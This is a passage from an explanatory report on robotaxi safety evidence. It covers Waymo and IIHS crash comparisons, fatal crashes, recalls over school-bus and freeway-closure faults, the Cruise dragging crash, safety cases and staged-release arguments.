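For injury crashes, both comparisons arrive at almost the same overall reduction, but by different routes:

| | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 | IIHS, injury crashes 2021–2024 | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
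| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 82% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 78% fewer | 71% fewer |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 81% fewer | 68% fewer |

Waymo counts about 2.2 times as many injury crashes per mile for its own cars as IIHS does, and the ratio is nearly the same in all three cities. This is probably because Waymo includes every alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers left out cases such as someone who complained of pain but walked away.

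The human benchmarks differ too. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.4 times the IIHS figure, roughly the difference that correcting for unreported crashes would produce. Waymo's count of its own crashes exceeds the IIHS count by a larger factor, so Waymo reports smaller reductions than IIHS does. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.3.

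Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland, although Waymo drove almost entirely in the city of San Francisco during their study. They consider this reasonable because people drive throughout the region. But Waymo's local benchmark is better for comparing drivers on the same streets, even though the company built it. On that comparison, the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

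The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Waymo's release notes say that Californian police data systematically miss crashes with only property damage. This underreporting lowers the recorded human rate for all crashes more than the rate for injury crashes. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles is also in California and shows a large reduction in both rates.

In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, while Waymo's newer figures show 86% fewer cyclist injuries. The IIHS result deserves little weight beside the larger record because it came from three collisions, and its interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

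### Empty cars and missing freeways

Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis often travel empty, on the way to their next passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people in the Waymo. If the rate had been the same for the empty cars as for the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's injury rate by the same factor would reduce the 81% advantage to about 74%.

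Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is strong evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people in danger is a real public benefit, unless empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it.

Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo says it still has too few driverless miles for a statistical comparison. Human drivers in the regions studied had 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways. A good record on city streets does not show how the system performs at freeway speeds, where a late reaction has worse consequences.

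### Who holds the data

Waymo supplies the mileage and writes the crash reports. IIHS analysed them independently, but it relied on the same mileage and reports, some of which were partly redacted. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations for this reason. The crash data have some safeguards, though nobody outside the company has an equivalent check on the mileage. NHTSA can investigate a company's reporting, Waymo publishes each crash's report number so that others can trace it, and the serious-injury count depends on police reports that Waymo did not write.

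Other critics point to city-wide figures. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. These figures are a fair reply to anyone who says robotaxis have already made a city safer. But they don't show how safely robotaxis drive, because there were too few robotaxis to change the totals visibly, even if none had ever crashed. In 2024, Waymo's driverless cars accounted for about 0.1% of the miles driven on surface streets in the San Francisco region.

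Even a crude crash rate is unavailable for other operators. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Tesla and Zoox must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and the same was true of Cruise before it closed. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, which would be a good record over 40 million miles but a bad one over four million. After removing duplicates from NHTSA's current file, the law firm Reyes Law counted 1,434 crashes of automated vehicles between June 2025 and July 2026. Waymo cars were in 1,200 of them, which mainly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet.

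NHTSA's order applies only to American roads, so it provides no data on robotaxis in China. Waymo's results are evidence about Waymo's system in the places where it drives, so another company cannot use them as evidence about its own.

### The fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Public records up to August 2026 contain three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars:

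- **San Francisco, January 2025.** The Waymo was stationary, according to the company's report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver.
- **Tempe, near Phoenix, September 2025.** An empty Waymo was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. Less than a second later, as Boing Boing (2025) reports, another vehicle ran over the fallen rider and fled.
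- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, gives the company's account: the robotaxi had detected him from about 150 feet away and had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour.

The Dallas crash happened outside the five areas and after June, so only the first two crashes count toward the 271.3 million miles. In the IIHS study, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

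Two fatal crashes are two thirds fewer than the six expected at the human benchmark rate, but a fleet with exactly that rate would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The exact confidence interval runs from 96% fewer than the benchmark to 21% more. The benchmark is also less certain than the one for injuries. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people, six is too high an estimate. With the national rate of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the expected number is 4.6, and the chance of two or fewer rises to 16%.

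The 95% reduction in serious crashes may not hold for deaths, on which evidence is missing. If fatal crashes had fallen by the same proportion, the expected number would have been about 0.3, with only a 4% chance of two or more. The two that occurred are too few to establish that deaths have fallen less than serious injuries, but they are a reason not to assume that both fell equally.

In all three cases, another vehicle started the sequence. The human benchmark also includes vehicles that others ran into, so a count of only the crashes that Waymo started would need a human benchmark restricted in the same way.

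Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result shows that the system would avoid many mistakes people make. The study cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the system would make, because it includes only crashes that humans had.

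### Why 271 million miles do not meet the RAND criterion

The record is 3.7 million miles short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and the fleet would have covered that distance in about a week at its spring pace. But their criterion requires that there be no deaths in those 275 million miles. A test planned to allow two deaths would need 578 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below the human rate in 2013.

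Counting vehicles in fatal crashes is fairer to a robotaxi than counting deaths. It lowers the required distance to 373 million miles at the national rate, but Waymo had not driven that far either. A tester who decided to allow two deaths only after two had occurred would overstate the confidence in the result.

So the driverless record supports a strong claim about injuries but not about deaths. The best estimate is that the system is less deadly than human drivers, but the data cannot yet rule out that it is equally deadly.

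### Which software do the miles describe?

Many versions of the software drove these miles. Waymo pools their records because separating them would leave too few crashes in each part, and notes that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking. The pooled rate is an average weighted by the miles each version drove. Recent versions count most because the fleet drove more than four times as far in the 18 months to June 2026 as in all the years before.

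Comparing the latest data with earlier releases shows how recent versions have performed. Waymo reported 92.11% fewer serious crashes for the period to December 2025, which corresponds to three crashes against the 38 expected of human drivers. By June 2026 the expected number had grown by 20, but no more serious crashes had been counted. By the rule of three, the versions used in those six months had a serious-crash rate below about 15% of the human one, with 95% confidence. If the Scottsdale crash is included, the bound rises to 24%. This is better evidence about the present system than the pooled figure, though it still averages over every version used in those months.

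A software version released last week has hardly any record of its own. According to Waymo, the total stood at about 220.6 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove roughly 50.7 million between April and June. At that pace, it drives five million miles in nine days. If an update to every car brought injury crashes back up to the human rate, Waymo would notice, because there would be about 19 in nine days instead of the usual three or four.

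Suppose the update leaves ordinary driving unchanged but introduces a rare fault that makes the fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers. Based on the IIHS rate, the fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in those nine days, but would still have a one-in-three chance of having none.

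## Which faults came to light only after release?

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes started moving again while its lights were still flashing. The fault did not show in the fleet's crash figures. Developers have found several faults like this only after their cars were driving without a human, and public records describe some of them in enough detail to ask why testing missed them.

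A fault may come to light only after release for four main reasons. Nobody may have listed the situation that exposes it, or testers may have listed the situation but tried too few variations. The developers may have specified the wrong behaviour, so the software did what they had asked. Or an earlier repair may have covered only some of the situations the fault affected. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same fault.

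### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals, and must stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars did not always do so. The company had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

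The feature for keeping out of the way predated the August release but had not caused this behaviour before. The main cause was an error in the specification, which did not always give staying stopped for a school bus precedence over letting priority vehicles through. The conflict had no visible effect until engineers changed a different part of the software, so earlier versions had a good record despite it.

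Earlier tests could have included this situation. Waymo had clearly planned for school buses, since its software had features for them. But the test would have had to continue after the car stopped, because the car would have passed a test that ended there. The test would also have had to put the car where the software might classify it as blocking the bus. Road tests in the weeks before an August release would have been little help, because few school buses run during the summer holidays.

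The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring, and in October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. By then a video from Atlanta had reached the news. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

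### After the school-bus repair

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and decided on a recall two weeks later. (This kind of recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and no car has to visit a workshop.) The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. The recall report's only description of how Waymo tested the repair is "successful validation".

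A convincing test of the repaired software would need many encounters. If the fault had affected one encounter in 200, then by the rule of three, about 600 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the repair had lowered the failure rate. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 6,000 encounters without a failure. The encounters would also have to vary as real ones do.

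On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes what followed in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

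The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. If this account is right, though, the November repair would probably not have helped. It addressed software that moved the car to let another vehicle through, but in January the car moved after a remote agent gave the wrong answer. Tests of the driving software alone could not have revealed this failure. Testing would also have to include remote agents working as they do in service.

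More incidents followed, including one on 25 March while children were boarding (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

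The repair may still have helped. The fault was widespread in the fleet for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next four, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to about six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging, although those months include the summer holidays and police do not cite every violation.

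The repair did not end the violations, so it is reasonable to say it did not generalise. It is still unknown whether the later incidents share a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, and did so again after two rounds of changes. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The figures in the third row come from documents for a later recall, which Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

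| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation identified and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
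| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide |

Construction zones are an obvious freeway situation to test, and testers can stage them with cones and signs. Waymo said that in the May events the software failed to recognise the zone, wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both. Failing to recognise the zone suggests that the tests covered too few layouts of signs and cones. The wrong priority is a fault in the specification, much like the school bus fault. A test with cones on an otherwise empty track would not reveal it, because it appears only when the car must also avoid another hazard.

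The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. The recall report does not describe how Waymo tested these changes. The autumn incidents show that this repair also failed to generalise, since it did not cover every kind of closure.

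Several of the failures came in groups, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, as one would expect when cars running the same software meet the same closure. After a repair, a fleet could drive for weeks without an incident merely because its routes included no closure of the difficult kind.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof, before it lifts the ban, that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo still tests there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, and said when it filed the latest recall that it was still working on a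 remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over a collision at an intersection. A car was following a police officer's directions, and the collision happened after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November. The listed situations evidently included officers directing traffic, but probably not the variation in which the officer is briefly hidden.

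An earlier recall, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, a car could detect water that it might be unable to cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in the car's response, so a test that checked only whether the software detected the water would have missed it.

### The Cruise crash

The most serious case involved Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

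*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, says the car pulled over to try to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing out of the way of traffic. The software had not detected the woman under the car. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), it had also failed to recognise that the other vehicle was about to hit her, and it lost track of her after that impact. Her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras while it dragged her.

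Cruise could hardly have missed the collision, but its crisis team didn't work out that the dragging had occurred until early the next morning. The contractors who provided remote assistance seem to have known about it almost immediately. Cruise later failed to volunteer this information to regulators. A developer can learn from a failure only if the people who decide what to repair hear about it.

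Cruise estimated that, before the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business's *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At those rates, five million miles of road tests would have had a 5% to 39% chance of including such a collision. A 95% chance would have required 30 million to 300 million miles.

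A staged test could have covered the dangerous part much more cheaply. Testers could have placed a dummy low on the ground, let the car touch it, and checked that the car then stayed still. They would not have needed to foresee how a person might end up there. Cruise had a subsystem for responding to collisions, so collisions in general were on its list of situations. The fault therefore seems to come from testing a listed situation too narrowly. But if nobody at Cruise had thought of a person under the car, that situation was missing from the list.

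The specification was also at fault, because it did not require the car to wait, after hitting a pedestrian, for a person to confirm that it may move. Such a rule would have prevented the dragging even if the cameras had missed her, as long as the software had recognised the first impact as a collision with a pedestrian. The rule would make some cars block traffic after harmless contacts, but that is much less serious than dragging someone.

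Cruise stopped its driverless operations on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November. The defect, as NHTSA quotes it, could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. Cruise deployed the corrected software to its test fleet with safety drivers, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Driving that fleet could show that the update caused no obvious new problems, but the cars would almost never have the kind of collision the update was meant to handle. Only staged or simulated collisions could test the repair. Cruise later closed, so the repaired version never built up a long driverless record.

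### Low crash rates and recurring faults

These faults are compatible with a low crash rate. On Waymo's human benchmark, average drivers are in a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. Suppose that Cruise's estimate was right, that every such collision caused a serious injury, and that this fault was the only cause of serious crashes in a fleet. The fleet would sometimes drag a pedestrian along the road, but it would still have 53% to 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Engineers could remove the fault once they knew of it.

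The school-bus fault does not appear in the crash statistics because no collision resulted from it. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 illegal passes, too few to show much about how dangerous the fault was. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of such an injury among those 25. The freeway incidents are also missing, because neither Waymo's crash comparison nor the one by IIHS includes freeways.

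Crash rates leave out some harms, such as a patient waiting longer for an ambulance. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports the letter alongside the IIHS crash comparison.

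Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal that crash rates are "a really important" measure of safety among many. They are the right evidence for whether replacing human drivers reduces injuries, but they do not show which behaviour to repair, or what will happen when a fleet meets more school buses or roadworks than before. Fault reports help with those questions, but they cannot show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers without a count of how often it met the same situations.

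### A biased sample

One objection is that news coverage determines which faults people hear about. A robotaxi that passes a school bus is more likely to make the news than a human driver who does the same. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district reported thousands of these violations in one school year, and officials said the vast majority involved human drivers. In the incident of 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

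Publicity can also draw attention to crashes that may not involve a fault. According to NHTSA, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary*, do not determine a probable cause. They therefore do not show that the system was at fault, and the case does not belong in any of the four categories.

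Faults that leave no witness or video are probably under-represented among the known cases. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but no such camera records a robotaxi that brakes late for a pedestrian in low sun and just misses. Faults that developers found and repaired before release are probably under-represented too, because they rarely become public. We therefore cannot tell from the known cases what share of faults testing catches, or which of the four causes is most common.

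A single well-documented case can still show that a particular fault existed. Recall reports are especially strong evidence because the company itself describes the defect and has little reason to invent one. They also show that some of the missed situations were ordinary, such as encounters with school buses, roadworks and police officers. Testing more unusual scenarios would not have caught these faults without more variations of the familiar ones.

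The school-bus and freeway failures both recurred after a recall meant to fix them. These cases show that a developer can identify a cause, change the software, report a remedy, and still see the same dangerous behaviour on the road within months. Two cases cannot establish how often repairs fail, especially since regulators look hardest at those that seem to have failed.

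## How can a release be justified when the testing is incomplete?

Every driverless service so far has opened with some situations untested, so its developer had to explain why the available evidence was good enough. Companies increasingly do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike in a test report, which only lists results, the developer must explain why those results support a release and what it has done about the gaps.

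### A small safety case

One branch of a robotaxi's safety case might use the earlier calculation for pedestrians in low sun:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian in low sun less than once in ten million miles |
| Argument | It meets such a pedestrian at most once per 1,000 miles, and fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of these encounters |
| Evidence | Logs of ordinary driving for the first number, and 36,900 simulated encounters without a failure for the second |
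| Doubt | The simulator does not reproduce glare from a wet road |

If the evidence is sound, it supports the claim with 95% confidence. But if the simulator leaves out glare, the evidence would not support the claim, because passing those tests doesn't show how the cameras cope with glare.

Suppose one in ten of these encounters happens on a wet road. The developer stages 300 crossings on a wet track in low sun, and the car brakes every time. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to 1% of such encounters. The car has one every 10,000 miles, so although the test has reduced the uncertainty, the car could still fail once per million miles, ten times as often as the claim allows.

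The developer could stage thousands more crossings, or it could take wet roads in low sun out of the ODD. The second option makes the doubt irrelevant, but the developer then needs evidence that the car can recognise these conditions and stop driving in them.

### Arguing for a claim and attacking it

Teams usually build a safety case by dividing the main claim into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. This procedure doesn't require anyone to ask about glare, so a team could complete the first three rows of the table and think the safety case was finished.

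In eliminative argumentation, the team instead lists reasons why the claim might be false, called defeaters, and gains confidence by ruling them out. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein set out the method in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A defeater can cast doubt on the claim itself, for example with a road log in which the car failed to detect a pedestrian at dusk. It can cast doubt on the evidence, as the missing glare does. It can also cast doubt on the step from evidence to claim. If every simulated pedestrian was a walking adult, for example, the passes may not apply to a running child.

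Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) eliminated out of the number identified, such as eight out of ten. That does not mean the claim is 80% likely to be true, because the two remaining doubts may matter more than the other eight. Splitting one doubt into five easy ones would also raise the score without making the car safer. The count leaves out doubts that nobody has raised, so it has much the same weakness as scenario coverage.

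Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, keeps the positive argument and adds a systematic search for defeaters. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary, it also calls for probabilistic treatment of evidence and a case that developers keep updating. A useful check is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. A simulator without glare would produce 36,900 passes whether or not the real car can handle glare, so the passes are not evidence that it can, however many there are.

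Both approaches improve on collecting favourable results, but neither can guarantee a complete list of doubts, because the list depends heavily on who compiles it. An engineer who has driven in Phoenix for years may never think of snow, and a team under pressure to release may prefer doubts it already knows how to answer.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

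Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer appointed by the government to investigate, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as if the work were complete. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

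Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. Robotaxi developers face the same temptation as the Nimrod team, because millions of good miles can make a fleet seem safe too. Yet the conflict in Waymo's software between staying stopped for school buses and clearing the way for them did no visible harm until another part of the software changed.

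Defenders of safety cases reply that bias can affect any assessment. A company that has to pass a fixed set of tests may tune its product to those tests, and a safety case at least lets critics see the reasoning. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, clearer and focused on risks, and suggested calling them "risk cases". Defenders also argue that independent reviewers can correct for the developer's bias, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser for the Nimrod, had not done that job properly. A reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse approval, and even then may share the developer's assumptions.

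Eliminative argumentation addresses Leveson's criticism most directly because it makes the search for dangers part of the method, but it does not remove the incentive to stop searching early.

### What the standards ask for

The central requirement of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Philip Koopman helped write and that first appeared in 2020, is a safety case. The developer has to consider long lists of hazards, failures and weak arguments, and justify omitting anything the standard requires. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. It also calls for an independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions in the case still hold after release. In the example above, one indicator could be how often the car meets pedestrians in low sun. If it met them once per 200 miles instead of the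 assumed once per 1,000, the argument would no longer support the claim.

Four ISO documents cover different aspects of ADS safety. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how controllable it is. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop and check the parts involved, down to individual software units. ISO 21448 adds an argument about functional insufficiencies, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, and continues to apply after release. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use AI. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating an ADS as a whole.

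These documents mostly specify what a developer should analyse and record. Two companies could follow all of them and still release systems with different crash rates, because the standards leave others to decide how much residual risk is acceptable.

### How Waymo decides

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides whether a release is justified. Waymo reviews its readiness before a major change, such as new software, a larger ODD or the removal of the human specialist from the car. Its guiding principle is the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineers and safety professionals judge the results of all its methods together rather than relying on a single measure. Removing the specialist calls for extra analysis, because the car then has to respond to its own breakdowns. A tiered system inside the company handles safety issues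 that arise from risk assessments, planned deployments and the fleet's experience on the road.

The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues, also from Waymo, applies this kind of review to each new software release, using the predicted crash rates and the tests of single events described earlier.

Weighing all the evidence together makes a team less likely to miss a fault with school buses because the predicted crash rate is low, or a high crash rate because the car did perfectly in staged tests. But people whose employer wants to release the product make the final judgement. Waymo has not published a formula for combining the evidence, so an outsider with the same data could not repeat the decision. A formula would be easier to check, but someone would have to put a number on things like trust in a simulator, and could tune those numbers to get the result they wanted.

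### Starting with few cars

Developers can limit the harm from a wrong release decision by deploying the system in stages. They begin with a small fleet in easy conditions, such as one dry city with wide streets and no freeways, and expand as the driving record from each stage provides evidence for the next.

According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, the researchers who worked out the mathematics of this practice consider it inevitable, because any claim about a new system's safety has a real chance of being wrong. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini call it "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022). Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the least favourable answer that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. The result is a limit on the chance of a failure in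 the next period of operation, rather than over the system's whole life.

The idea is easiest to see in a simple case. An assessor believes with probability θ that the car is free of a certain dangerous fault and will never fail because of it. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability q in each mile. The fleet drives n miles without a failure and is about to drive m more. Write x for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first n miles. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a failure in the next m miles is

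(1 − θ)x(1 − xᵐᐟⁿ) / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

Since nobody knows q, the assessor uses the value that makes this chance highest. If q is large, a faulty car would almost certainly have failed already. If q is tiny, it will probably survive the next stage too. The worst case lies in between. For a θ of 90%, the formula gives these limits:

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure during it |
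|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles already driven | 0.4% |
| The same as the miles already driven | 2.6% |
| Ten times the miles already driven | 7.3% |

With no earlier miles, the limit would be 10%. A developer who wants to keep the risk of each stage below 3% could therefore double the total mileage each time, but not multiply it by ten.

A staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt before anyone reacts, but if the car has the fault, a failure will still come sooner or later. Suppose the fault causes a serious crash every million miles, and engineers need a week after the first crash to find the cause and stop the fleet. If each car drives 250 miles a day, a fleet of 100 cars would have about 0.2 further crashes in that week on average, while a fleet of 10,000 would have about 18.

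These limits hold only if the 90% is based on engineering evidence, the software stays the same, failures in different miles are independent, someone notices every failure, and the next miles resemble the earlier ones. Staged release breaks the last of these assumptions most often. Adding cars on the same streets satisfies it reasonably well, but moving from dry suburbs to a rainy city centre does not, because the software may have a fault that only rain exposes. The earlier record therefore helps least when a developer adds cars and moves to harder roads at the same time.

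Staged release also works only if the developer is ready to go back a stage. Waymo went back a stage when it stopped its driverless freeway trips in November 2026, but it had returned to freeways in June relying on a repair that turned out to be incomplete.

### Does waiting cost lives?

In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND (2017) argue that demanding near perfection before release would kill people. They compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under many different assumptions about how quickly the technology would spread and improve. Earlier release saved more lives over the long term in every case they explored, often more than half a million, and over the short term in nearly every case.

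The main reason is that a delay leads to deaths that an earlier release would have prevented. If 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and automated vehicles that are 10% safer than human drivers could take over a tenth of the driving, they would prevent 400 deaths a year. Waiting five years for something better would therefore mean 2,000 more deaths. The wait might still save more lives overall if the cars released later were much safer than the early ones would have become by then. Kalra and Groves assume that early cars also improve, partly because developers learn from their use, so the strict policy rarely saves more lives overall.

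Koopman objects that an average benefit does not excuse every risk. A surgeon who has saved lives is still responsible for running a red light. Likewise, in Koopman's view, a company should not release a car with a dangerous fault it could have repaired, or one that drives negligently in some situations, even if its fleet is safer than human drivers overall. He is also concerned about risk shifting from one group to another, for example if a system halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths.

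A supporter of early release can answer that the people who would die because of a delay also have a claim to protection, even though nobody can identify them. This argument is serious when delay is the only alternative, but often the developer has other options. It may be able to repair the fault in a few weeks, or to release the car only on roads where the fault doesn't matter. In those cases, most of the benefit is available without the avoidable risk.

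The permissive policy is also hard to apply, because somebody has to know that the cars are 10% safer. Showing a 10% improvement in the death rate with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for a 20% improvement. No developer can drive that far before release, so the choice is between releasing a car that is probably somewhat safer and waiting for more certainty.

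The amount of harm a wrong estimate could do then matters as well. If there is a one-in-six chance that the cars are 50% deadlier than human drivers and would take 2,000 more lives a year, that cancels a five-in-six chance of an expected gain of 400. A fleet of that size would reveal such an error within weeks, so the actual loss would be much smaller if someone stopped the cars. This is a good argument for releasing a small fleet early, monitoring it closely and committing to withdraw it if it proves too dangerous. Both sides could largely accept that, though they would still disagree about a known fault that is rare and expensive to repair.

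### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the forum adopted the UN rules as two texts, because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for the agreement under which a country's authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the other agreement, whose members include the United States.

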